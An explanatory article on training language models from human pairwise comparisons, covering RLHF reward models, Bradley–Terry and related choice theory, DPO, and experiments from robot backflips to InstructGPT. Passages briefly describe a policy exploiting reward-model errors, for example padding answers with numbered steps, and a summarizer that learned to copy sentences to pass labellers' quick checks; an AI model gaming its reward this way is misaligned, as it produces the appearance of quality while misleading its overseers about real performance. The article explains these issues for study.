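# Human pairwise comparisons as a training signal for language models: costs, alternatives and assumptions about values

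## How a choice between two answers trains a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by calculating how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chat assistants on these models and have long used human judgements to shape how the assistants answer. A person reads two answers to the same request and records which is better. This record is called a comparison, or preference label, and people paid to make comparisons are called labellers. The best-known way to use comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers developed on simulated robots and Atari games. In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to make a model called InstructGPT follow written instructions. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same methods with small changes to data collection.

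### From raw text to an assistant

Developers first train a language model solely to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model contains a good deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes typing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" into a large model that had received only this initial training. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. A model with further training answered the same prompt in two sentences, giving the name and the dates in office.

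Post-training is all the training that follows the initial stage. Lambert divides it into instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers to respond in a question-and-answer format; preference tuning, which includes RLHF; and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. In early 2023, interest in post-training was mostly in RLHF. RLHF is now one of several components, and recipes differ a lot between developers.

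### One comparison, step by step

For example, a tenant might write that their landlord is keeping the whole deposit to pay for cleaning, and ask what to do. The developer runs the model twice on this prompt and gets two different answers, because the model picks each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns.

Answer A tells the tenant to write to the landlord, ask for an itemised list of deductions with receipts, and check it against the inventory from the start of the tenancy. Answer B is longer and warmer. It adds that the landlord has broken the law by not returning the deposit within fourteen days, a deadline that exists in some places but not where this tenant lives. Neither answer mentions the free dispute service that could settle the matter. A labeller reads both and picks A.

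That choice first trains a separate model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Developers usually make it from a language model by replacing the part that outputs word probabilities with one that outputs a single number. Suppose the reward model initially gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.9. The labeller chose A, so the training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to raise A's score relative to B's. If A had already scored far above B, the procedure would have changed almost nothing. Only the gap between the two scores matters, and a rule called the Bradley–Terry model relates the size of that gap to the chance that a person picks one answer over the other.

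A single label changes the reward model very little. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained theirs on about 33,000 prompts in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT. Labellers from a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Across all these pairs, the reward model can learn any features of a text that tend to go with being chosen, whether or not the developer had them in mind.

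The next stage trains the assistant itself by reinforcement learning, in which a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat, where "turn the heater on below 70 degrees" is a policy. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer, so the policy is the model being trained, which gives each possible answer a probability. During training, the policy repeatedly produces an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels. The labeller who chose between two answers about a deposit may therefore influence what the model tells a worker whose employer has withheld a final wage, although no person judged an answer to that question.

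The reward model only approximates the labellers' judgments, so a policy trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit its errors. If labellers happened to choose answers with numbered steps, the policy might earn a high score with forty numbered steps of padding. To guard against this, developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of a copy of the model saved before this stage. The starting model would almost never have produced forty steps, so the penalty can cancel the reward for them. A weight, λ, sets how much the penalty counts, and a larger λ keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

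Developers can then repeat the process, collecting new comparisons between answers from the improved policy and training a new reward model on them. Some skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, a shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both methods rely on people choosing between two answers.

### What the labeller sees

The screen for comparing answers has changed little over the years. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like assistants that draw on personal details from earlier conversations. Its 87 participants saw one of their own past queries with two answers side by side. They marked a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and could add a note. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, compares this common five-point scale with an eight-point one, which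 forces a choice because it has no middle. Anthropic used an eight-point scale for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its workers chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn, and continued the conversation from the one they chose. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA, used a more elaborate version and published more than 40,000 comparisons with the full guidelines for making them.

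Labellers usually record more than the reward model ever receives:

| Project | What labellers recorded | What the developers kept for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | A 1–7 score and yes/no flags for each answer, then a ranking with ties allowed | Pairs from the ranking, without the ties |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | A choice between two replies, with its strength | Plain choices of equal weight, without the weakest |
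| Wang and colleagues | Six strengths of preference or "neither response is valid", 1–5 ratings, a short written reason | An average of the three labellers who agreed most, without averaged ties |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | A five-point preference, with optional notes | Only the "much better" choices, as plain choices |

Most of these projects reduce graded preferences to a simple choice between two answers. Wang and colleagues are a partial exception, since they trained with a version of the usual method that gives stronger preferences more weight. Discarding slight preferences can be justified, though, because they may be less reliable. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again three days later, they chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases they had first rated "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 they had rated "slightly" better.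 The second figure is not far from chance, although the numbers are small.

The instructions matter as much as the scale. Ouyang and colleagues asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and while collecting training data they told labellers to put helpfulness first. A labeller who preferred answer B's fuller explanation could have chosen it and still followed the instructions. For the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A much more helpful answer could still win if it was only slightly less truthful than its rival, but not in a "high stakes domain" such as legal advice. Under that rule, answer B should lose because it gives a false deadline. Wang and colleagues told labellers to skip requests for legal, medical, financial or insurance advice, which would have kept the tenant's question out of the data. Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what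 "helpful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, which are much easier to spot than a wrong deadline in tenancy law.

### Writing, scoring and choosing

Choosing between two answers is one of three basic ways a person can teach a model how to answer the tenant. The labeller could instead write a demonstration, which is the answer the tenant ought to get. Training on it makes the model more likely to produce that text, word by word. Ouyang and colleagues began with demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts before they collected any rankings. The labeller could also give answer A a score on its own, say 5 out of 7. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply collect a crude form of score from ordinary users.

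Scores and comparisons are easy to confuse because a labeller may record either as a single digit. A "2" on a five-point preference scale means that A is somewhat better than B, but it doesn't show how good either answer is. Scores can be converted into comparisons. If A got 5 and B got 3, A wins, and some developers build their pairs this way, by matching the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. A single comparison can't be converted back into scores, because A would beat B whether they scored 5 and 3 or 2 and 1.

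In a demonstration, unlike a score or a comparison, the person writes the answer. A labeller who knew about the free dispute service could include it in a demonstration, but in a comparison could only choose between two answers that leave it out. However, a comparison marks one answer as something to move away from, which a demonstration alone does not do. Lambert reports that common practice is to train on orderings and keep scores as supporting information.

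### Better is not the same as good

The label "chosen" means that an answer was judged better than the other one on the screen, not that it was judged good. Lambert points out that a comparison can be useful for training even when every answer to the prompt is wrong. The guidelines from Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets both the date and the city wrong. The other gets the date and the city right but names England. Labellers should prefer the first answer, even though it has two errors and the second has only one, because the user asked about the winner.

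The deposit case works the same way. Answer A won because it avoided a false claim about the law, but it doesn't mention a dispute service, which would be the most useful information for the tenant. The reward model receives the same kind of record it would receive if both answers were excellent and one was slightly clearer. Other pairs may correct this if one of their answers mentions a dispute service and a labeller prefers it for that reason. Otherwise, the comparisons contain no evidence that mentioning one makes an answer better.

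Some projects let labellers reject both answers. Wang and colleagues, for example, offered the option "neither response is valid" and removed any pair that even one labeller had marked that way. But their guidelines reserve the option for egregious failures, where both answers rate 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness, so a pair of mediocre answers stays in the data and one of them is still marked as better.

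Each comparison provides rather little information. It records one person's ordering of two texts, often without the strength of the preference, and doesn't guarantee that the winner was good. Why did developers settle on comparisons when scores and demonstrations seem to provide more information? How much money and time do comparisons take, how often are they wrong, and how much do they improve a model? Could another language model, a checklist or an automatic test replace the labeller, or does the theory of how machines might learn human values suggest a different kind of evidence? What must anyone assume in order to treat a choice between two letters of advice as a sign of what a person values, and then to combine it with the choices of thousands of strangers as if they all wanted the same thing?

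## How many choices become one numerical score

The formula that turns comparisons into scores is much older than language models. Psychologists and statisticians developed it to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or the taste of roast pork.

### Handwriting, taste tests and choice

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an early version in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He wanted to place handwriting specimens, children's drawings and opinions on disputed public issues on a scale. He started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens several times does not always pick the same one. Thurstone supposed that each specimen makes an impression that varies around a typical strength, and that the observer picks whichever impression is stronger at that moment. This variation often reverses the order of two specimens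 of similar quality, but almost never does so when one is far better. The proportion of wins therefore shows how far apart the specimens are on the scale.

In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the impressions follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every specimen. A specimen that wins 70% of the time is then about 0.74 standard deviations above its rival. *Three Psychophysical Laws* explains that the proportions in this law are of similar judgments, not correct ones, so nobody needs to know which specimen is really better. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit of the scale "frankly subjective", but added that the method allows checks of internal consistency.

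The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, and Bradley's interest came from taste tests. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) explains that tasting tires the senses, so people judge more easily when they have only a few samples at a time. The model gives each recipe a positive number for its worth, and a recipe's chance of beating another is its own worth divided by the sum of both. A recipe with a worth of 7 has a 70% chance of beating one with a worth of 3. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess competitions in 1929.

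Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived the formula in the 1950s from a general rule about choice, known as his choice axiom. The axiom implies that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) restates Luce's main result. If every option has some chance of being picked, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a score r such that its chance is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Luce later called the axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality", but according to Decision Science News he had offered it as a simple theory with testable consequences, not as the correct one.

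The axiom can fail when two answers are nearly identical. Suppose a labeller picks answer A over answer B 70% of the time, and the developer adds a copy of A with one comma moved. Under the axiom, the odds between A and B stay at 7 to 3 and the copy is as likely to be picked as A, so B's share falls from 30% to about 18%. In practice, the labeller would probably split the 70% between the two copies and still pick B 30% of the time.

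When there are only two options, though, it hardly matters which theory a developer starts from. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, describes how Luce's axiom is equivalent to Thurstone's theory for pairs if the difference between two impressions follows a logistic curve instead of a normal one. The two curves are so similar that both theories give almost identical predictions.

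### From wins to a gap in reward

For two answers to the same prompt, developers usually write the Bradley–Terry model like this:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

P is the probability that a labeller picks A, and r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, or scores, of the two answers. The sigmoid function, σ, turns the gap between them into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from labellers' choices. If they picked A in 70 of 100 comparisons, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85.

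Developers usually have thousands of different pairs of answers with one or a few labels each, rather than 100 choices between the same two answers. A single label would imply a 100% win rate and an infinite gap between the two scores. Reward models avoid this problem by scoring answers on their features, so that each comparison also provides evidence about other answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a simple form. The language model converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Developers can then find the weights by applying logistic regression, a standard statistical procedure, to the difference between the two answers' lists in each pair.

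Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeller chose (the winner), y_l is the loser, and n is the number of comparisons. Σ means the sum over all comparisons, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the reward model assigns high probability to the choices people made.

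In the deposit example, the reward model initially scored answer A at 0.2 and answer B at 0.9. The gap was −0.7, so the model gave the labeller's choice, A, only a 33% chance, and the loss for that comparison was 1.10. If A had been 3 points ahead, the loss would have been 0.05. The strength of each comparison's push on the gap is one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.67 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so training changes almost nothing once the preferred answer is far ahead.

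The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes neither the predictions nor the loss. Since labellers compare answers to the same prompt, a developer could add a different constant for each prompt without changing either. So a score of 2 for advice about a deposit and a score of 1 for a cake recipe don't show that the advice is the better answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers must either fix a zero point by convention or use the scores only to compare and rank.

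The unit of reward is arbitrary too. A fuller version of the formula is σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where β is how strongly choices depend on the difference in reward. Doubling β and halving every reward gives the same predictions, so developers normally set β to 1. A gap of 0.85 could then come from a small difference that people notice reliably or a large one that they often miss. The problem is worse if some items are harder to judge than others. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, but one gap is only two-thirds of the other because impressions vary more for some items.

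### Adding a third answer

Suppose B beats C, a third answer to the tenant, 70% of the time. A is 0.85 above B and B is 0.85 above C, so A is about 1.69 above C. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time. (Thurstone's Case V would predict 85%.) This prediction could be wrong, so the assumption of a single scale can be tested.

Suppose labellers picked A over C only 55% of the time. No set of scores can fit all three results. The first two rates put A above B and B above C by equal amounts, so A is twice as far above C as it is above B. If a larger gap never reduces the chance of winning, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The same limit holds if we replace σ with another rising curve, or give each answer its own amount of variation, as Thurstone's fuller versions do. In those versions, the spread of the difference between A and C can't exceed the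 sum of the spreads for A and B and for B and C, so the prediction stays at 70% or more.

With 100 choices for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit would predict rates of about 58%, 58% and 67%. Each prediction would be off by more than ten percentage points, but the reward model would still produce three scores.

Such a pattern could arise if labellers notice different things in different pairs. They might choose between A and B on accuracy, between B and C on completeness, and between A and C on tone. Bradley reports that when his model failed to fit, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have influenced judgments whenever those items appeared. Labellers may also disagree with each other, as two judges of roast pork did in one of his examples.

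### Rankings, ties and strong preferences

Some developers ask labellers to rank several answers at once. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, because each answer pairs with K−1 others and dividing by 2 avoids counting each pair twice.

A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but these are not independent. If a labeller puts A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine answers, whereas 36 independent choices could turn out in about 69 billion ways. Misreading one answer can also affect all eight pairs that contain it. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, their reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. They avoided this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together and averaging their losses.

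A ranking also cannot show inconsistent preferences. A labeller who compares pairs separately might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

A developer can apply Luce's formula to a whole ranking instead of splitting it into pairs. The probability of the ranking is the chance that the top answer wins among all K, multiplied by the chance that the next answer wins among those that remain, and so on. This correctly treats the ranking as one observation. However, it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives for sets of three or more answers, and that assumption can fail when some of the answers are near-copies.

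Thurstone's law and the original Bradley–Terry model don't allow for ties, so many developers drop them. Suppose 70 labellers choose A, 30 choose B and 100 say the answers are equally good. Dropping the ties leaves a gap of 0.85, the same as if nobody had thought the answers equal. Counting each tie as half a win for both answers would reduce the gap to ln(120/80) ≈ 0.41. Bradley describes two extensions of the model that predict ties as well as wins. In one, which Davidson proposed in 1970, a tie is most likely when the two items have equal worth and becomes less likely as the difference in worth grows.

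Whether to drop ties depends on the purpose. Bradley notes that dropping them gives the most powerful test of whether two products differ at all, but that estimating a product's likely market share requires a different approach. Training a reward model seems closer to estimating market share, because the size of the gap between responses affects how far the policy will move.

The basic loss also treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference. Another method subtracts a margin from the score gap, so that a strongly preferred response has to outscore the other by more before the loss becomes small. With either change, the score gap no longer corresponds directly to a win rate.

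### Training the policy without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the fact that only differences in reward matter. The reasoning starts from the goal of the reinforcement learning stage, which is to find the policy that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. The average runs over answers that the policy produces. The part after the minus sign is the KL penalty, with weight λ.

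The policy that does best on this measure is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The policy π* multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. The goal equals λ log Z(x) minus λ times the KL divergence between π and π*, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so no policy can do better than π*.

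Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward that a policy implies:

r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x)

This looks unhelpful, because calculating Z(x) would mean adding up over every possible answer. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives, for one comparison,

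loss = −log σ(λ log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − λ log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Everything in this expression is a probability that a language model can calculate, so the developer can adjust the policy directly to reduce the loss.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce A and B, and labellers prefer A 70% of the time. With λ = 1, the best policy produces A 7/3 times as often as B, which matches the labellers' odds. With λ = 0.1, it produces A (7/3)^10, or about 4,800, times as often as B. A small λ can thus turn a modest majority into near-certainty. This also applies to ordinary RLHF, since both methods have the same best policy.

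DPO removes the reward model but keeps the assumption about choices. Given win rates of 70%, 70% and 55%, it would tend towards the same poor compromise. It can also run into the infinite gap problem. If A wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as A becomes more probable relative to B, whatever the value of λ. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, describe a variant called identity preference optimisation, which uses a squared error instead to make the KL penalty more effective when labellers always choose the same answer.

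### Does one scale fit real choices?

Dumoulin and colleagues simulated an annotator whose choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and a small network trained on about 33,000 of these choices recovered the annotator's preferences. They also found that a wrong assumption about how an annotator chooses can produce a badly tuned policy, so how well the formula describes real choices matters.

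Testing this requires repeated comparisons among the same few items. Bradley analysed a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of one product. He compared the Bradley–Terry model with a looser one that gives every pair its own win rate and so fits any data perfectly. The Bradley–Terry model's fit was worse by no more than chance would explain, and Bradley wrote that it usually fitted well in his fairly extensive experience of food and consumer testing. But four versions of one product have a lot in common, while two answers about a deposit can differ in accuracy, length, tone and legal detail, which makes the kind of failure Bradley described more likely.

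Recent evidence comes mainly from choices made by language models, which can repeat a comparison as often as a researcher likes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven models that anyone can download. Each model chose between every pair of 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which US city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. The researchers varied the wording and showed each pair in both orders.

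They then tested a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Choices based on a single scale, with the same kind of random variation for every item, satisfy this condition. In nearly all cases, the models violated it more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

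Choices that fail the test can still come from a single ordering if the two rates differ and some items vary more than others, as Thurstone allowed. But unequal variation can't explain a full circle like the one with the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry scales, each with its own probability of governing a particular choice and its own rate of random guessing. A mixture can produce the pattern that a single scale could not fit. If 40% of choices follow the order A, B, C, 30% follow B, C, A, 15% follow C, A, B and 15% follow A, C, B, then A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 55% of the time. When the researchers hid some pairs and predicted the results, the mixture did as well as or better than a single scale in most cases. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and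 city populations.

The mixture does not fully explain the inconsistency. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the model's choices were significantly inconsistent even though one scale took essentially all the weight. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several orderings from random variation that is correlated between items. Extra scales may also reflect confusion rather than different values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its scales and 41st in its main one.

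The study has much less evidence about people. The researchers fitted their mixture to only one set of human choices, votes from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. They found three orderings. The first accounted for 59% of the choices and protected children and pregnant women. The second accounted for 26% and protected law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives. The third, at 15%, had no clear interpretation. The researchers reported no transitivity test for the human votes and no predictions of hidden pairs. Because the votes came from many people, the result also can't show whether individuals switch between orderings or different people hold different ones. It shows that a mixture can describe the pooled votes, but it doesn't show that a single scale can't describe them.

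Dropping the single scale also creates a practical problem, because reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer. A mixture gives each answer several scores, and a model that compares two answers directly and predicts the winner gives neither a score of its own. The developer then needs another way to produce the number, such as averaging each answer's win rates against the others. In the example with 70%, 70% and 55%, this gives 62.5% for A, 50% for B and 37.5% for C. But these figures depend on which answers are in the set, so adding several weak answers that only B beats easily could put B ahead of A.

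## Why people were asked to compare instead of score or demonstrate

Researchers asked people to compare answers for three practical reasons. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce themselves. They also seem to compare more consistently than they score. And once a reward model has learned to predict their choices, a few thousand judgements can guide training that involves millions of attempts. The drawbacks are that each comparison gives a developer little information and that people's choices may not fit a single scale.

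Only the claim about consistency is a reason to choose comparisons over scores. The argument about recognition is a reason not to rely on demonstrations, but it applies to scores too, because someone who can't do a backflip can still give one a mark out of ten. The argument about a learned reward is a reason not to have a person judge every attempt, but a reward model can learn from scores as well as from comparisons.

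### Learning a backflip from short clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, gives three reasons for using comparisons on tasks whose reward is hard to write down, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A programmer could write a formula that roughly captures the goal, but a robot might then score well on it without doing what anyone wanted. A person could demonstrate the task, but that is hard when the robot has many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. A person could also watch the robot and reward it directly, but reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of practice, too many for a person to watch.

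Their system ran three processes at once. A policy practised in a simulation while a standard algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward. The system showed a person pairs of clips from this practice, and the person picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. A reward model learned from all the choices so far. It gave each moment a reward, added up the rewards over each clip and used the totals to predict choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. The predicted chance that a person picks the clip with the higher total therefore never rises above 95%.

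Each clip lasted one to two seconds. People need a while to work out what is happening in even a very short clip, so showing them single frames was an inefficient use of their time. Beyond a certain length, judging time increased in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest length at which this was true.

The first tests used tasks that already had a reward formula, which the researchers hid from the policy and used only to measure the results. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robot tasks, a policy trained on 700 human choices performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. For a robot called Ant, human choices worked better than those of a simulated labeller that always picked the clip with more true reward. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips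 in which the robot stood upright, and this guidance turned out to help.

Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human choices each, though the policy improved a lot on most of them. In the driving game Enduro, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result from human labels came from a single training run, and one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks, so the details deserve less weight than the general pattern.

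The researchers then tried behaviours for which no reward formula existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves. The backflip is still the clearest example of the argument about recognition, since a person only needs to know what a backflip looks like to judge one. The experiment shows that recognition was enough, but nobody tried to teach the robot by demonstration, so it doesn't show that demonstrations would have failed.

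### Judging a summary and writing one

Comparisons are useful for teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip because most people can't steer the robot through one themselves. But most people can summarise a short post, so for writing tasks the case for comparisons has to be that they can train a model to write better text than the available demonstrations.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation might hold a model back because training on demonstrations does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as using a different synonym. It also teaches the model to reproduce poor demonstrations along with good ones.

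OpenAI had first tried comparisons on language a year earlier. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Labellers picked the best of four texts because much of the work was reading the prompt, which they had to do only once for all four. The reward model learned from these choices using Luce's formula for four options.

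Two of the tasks were about style. Labellers read a passage from a book and chose the continuation that was most "positive and happy" or, in the other task, most "vividly descriptive". People preferred the models trained on 5,000 choices per task to the starting model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. For happiness, people also preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time over one trained to score well on an automatic classifier of Amazon reviews. This is fairly good evidence that human judgements contained something the classifier missed.

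Summaries went less well, even with 60,000 choices. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, and labellers slightly preferred a program that copied the first three sentences of the text. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. If so, those labellers were judging something easier than the quality of a summary, and the model learned to satisfy that test.

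The labellers had noticed a real fault in the demonstrations, though. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, the copying model was accurate in 26 on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues later saw the same preference for the opening sentences of news articles and examined the 20 cases where it was strongest. The human-written summary had left out a key point in 13 of them and added information that wasn't in the article in 10. These summaries were originally highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

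Stiennon and colleagues also changed how they collected comparisons. They trained labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and gave them regular feedback. Before reading a Reddit post and comparing two summaries of it, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to say, which exposed ambiguities. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting 64,832 comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on demonstrations. The best model's summaries were longer than the human-written ones, but people still preferred them about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length.

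This became one of the best-known results in favour of comparisons, but more effort went into the comparisons than into the demonstrations. The demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts, while the comparisons came from trained and supervised labellers. A fair test would have required paying the same labellers to spend the same hours writing good summaries. Stiennon and colleagues considered this but decided it was too expensive. Their experiment shows that adding careful comparisons to free demonstrations works better than using free demonstrations alone.

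### When comparisons add to imitation

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) studied a more general version of the question in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters either to imitate good answers or to tell better answers from worse ones, then measured accuracy on nine datasets, for example by how often a model picked the better of two summaries.

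On three of the sets, including the summaries from OpenAI, answers fell on a long scale from bad to excellent. Models that had learned to rank answers did much better on these sets than models that had learned to imitate, and their lead tended to grow with model size. The other six sets had only two grades, such as code that passes its tests and code that fails. On these, models that had learned to tell answers apart had almost no advantage over those that imitated. Comparisons therefore seem most useful for tasks like the tenant's letter, where many answers are acceptable and some are better than others.

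However, the test measured how well a model recognised good answers, which is what a ranking model is trained to do. Askell and colleagues expected that a model that did this better would also train a better policy, but they did not test that here.

### What InstructGPT showed

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach from summaries to instructions of almost any kind. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. Even an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

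These figures are weak evidence about comparisons themselves, because InstructGPT learned from demonstrations first. It is more useful to compare it with the model trained only on those demonstrations, whose answers it beat about 73% of the time. The later stages therefore helped considerably, but they also added human work on another 33,000 prompts and a round of reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues did not report what would have happened if the labellers had spent that time writing more demonstrations, if the reward model had learned from the 1–7 scores that labellers also gave, or if training had skipped the demonstrations. InstructGPT shows that comparisons work well after demonstrations, but not that they can replace demonstrations or that they are better than scores.

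Labellers' preferences also served as both the training signal and the main test. A model trained on labellers' choices has an advantage when labellers compare it with a rival. The researchers partly addressed this by hiring a separate group who had produced no training data, and that group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labellers.

The assistant Anthropic trained in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* came closer to learning from comparisons alone. Labellers didn't write example answers for it. Instead, the starting model had been trained to behave as if it always had a long prompt of sample conversations. Askell and colleagues had developed this technique with 14 conversations that two of them made up, so demonstrations still played a small part. Workers then supplied about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness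 and 44,000 for harmlessness. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model and picked the worse reply. The researchers later regretted this because it gave the model few examples of handling a provocation well.

The same project provides the most direct test of whether training on people's judgments can make a model write better than people do. Anthropic paid professional writers to produce the assistant's side of conversations, and workers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. The researchers warned that this may not reflect performance on real tasks. Still, the model did at least as well as the professional writers in this comparison, though the workers who helped train it had mostly chosen between replies rather than written them.

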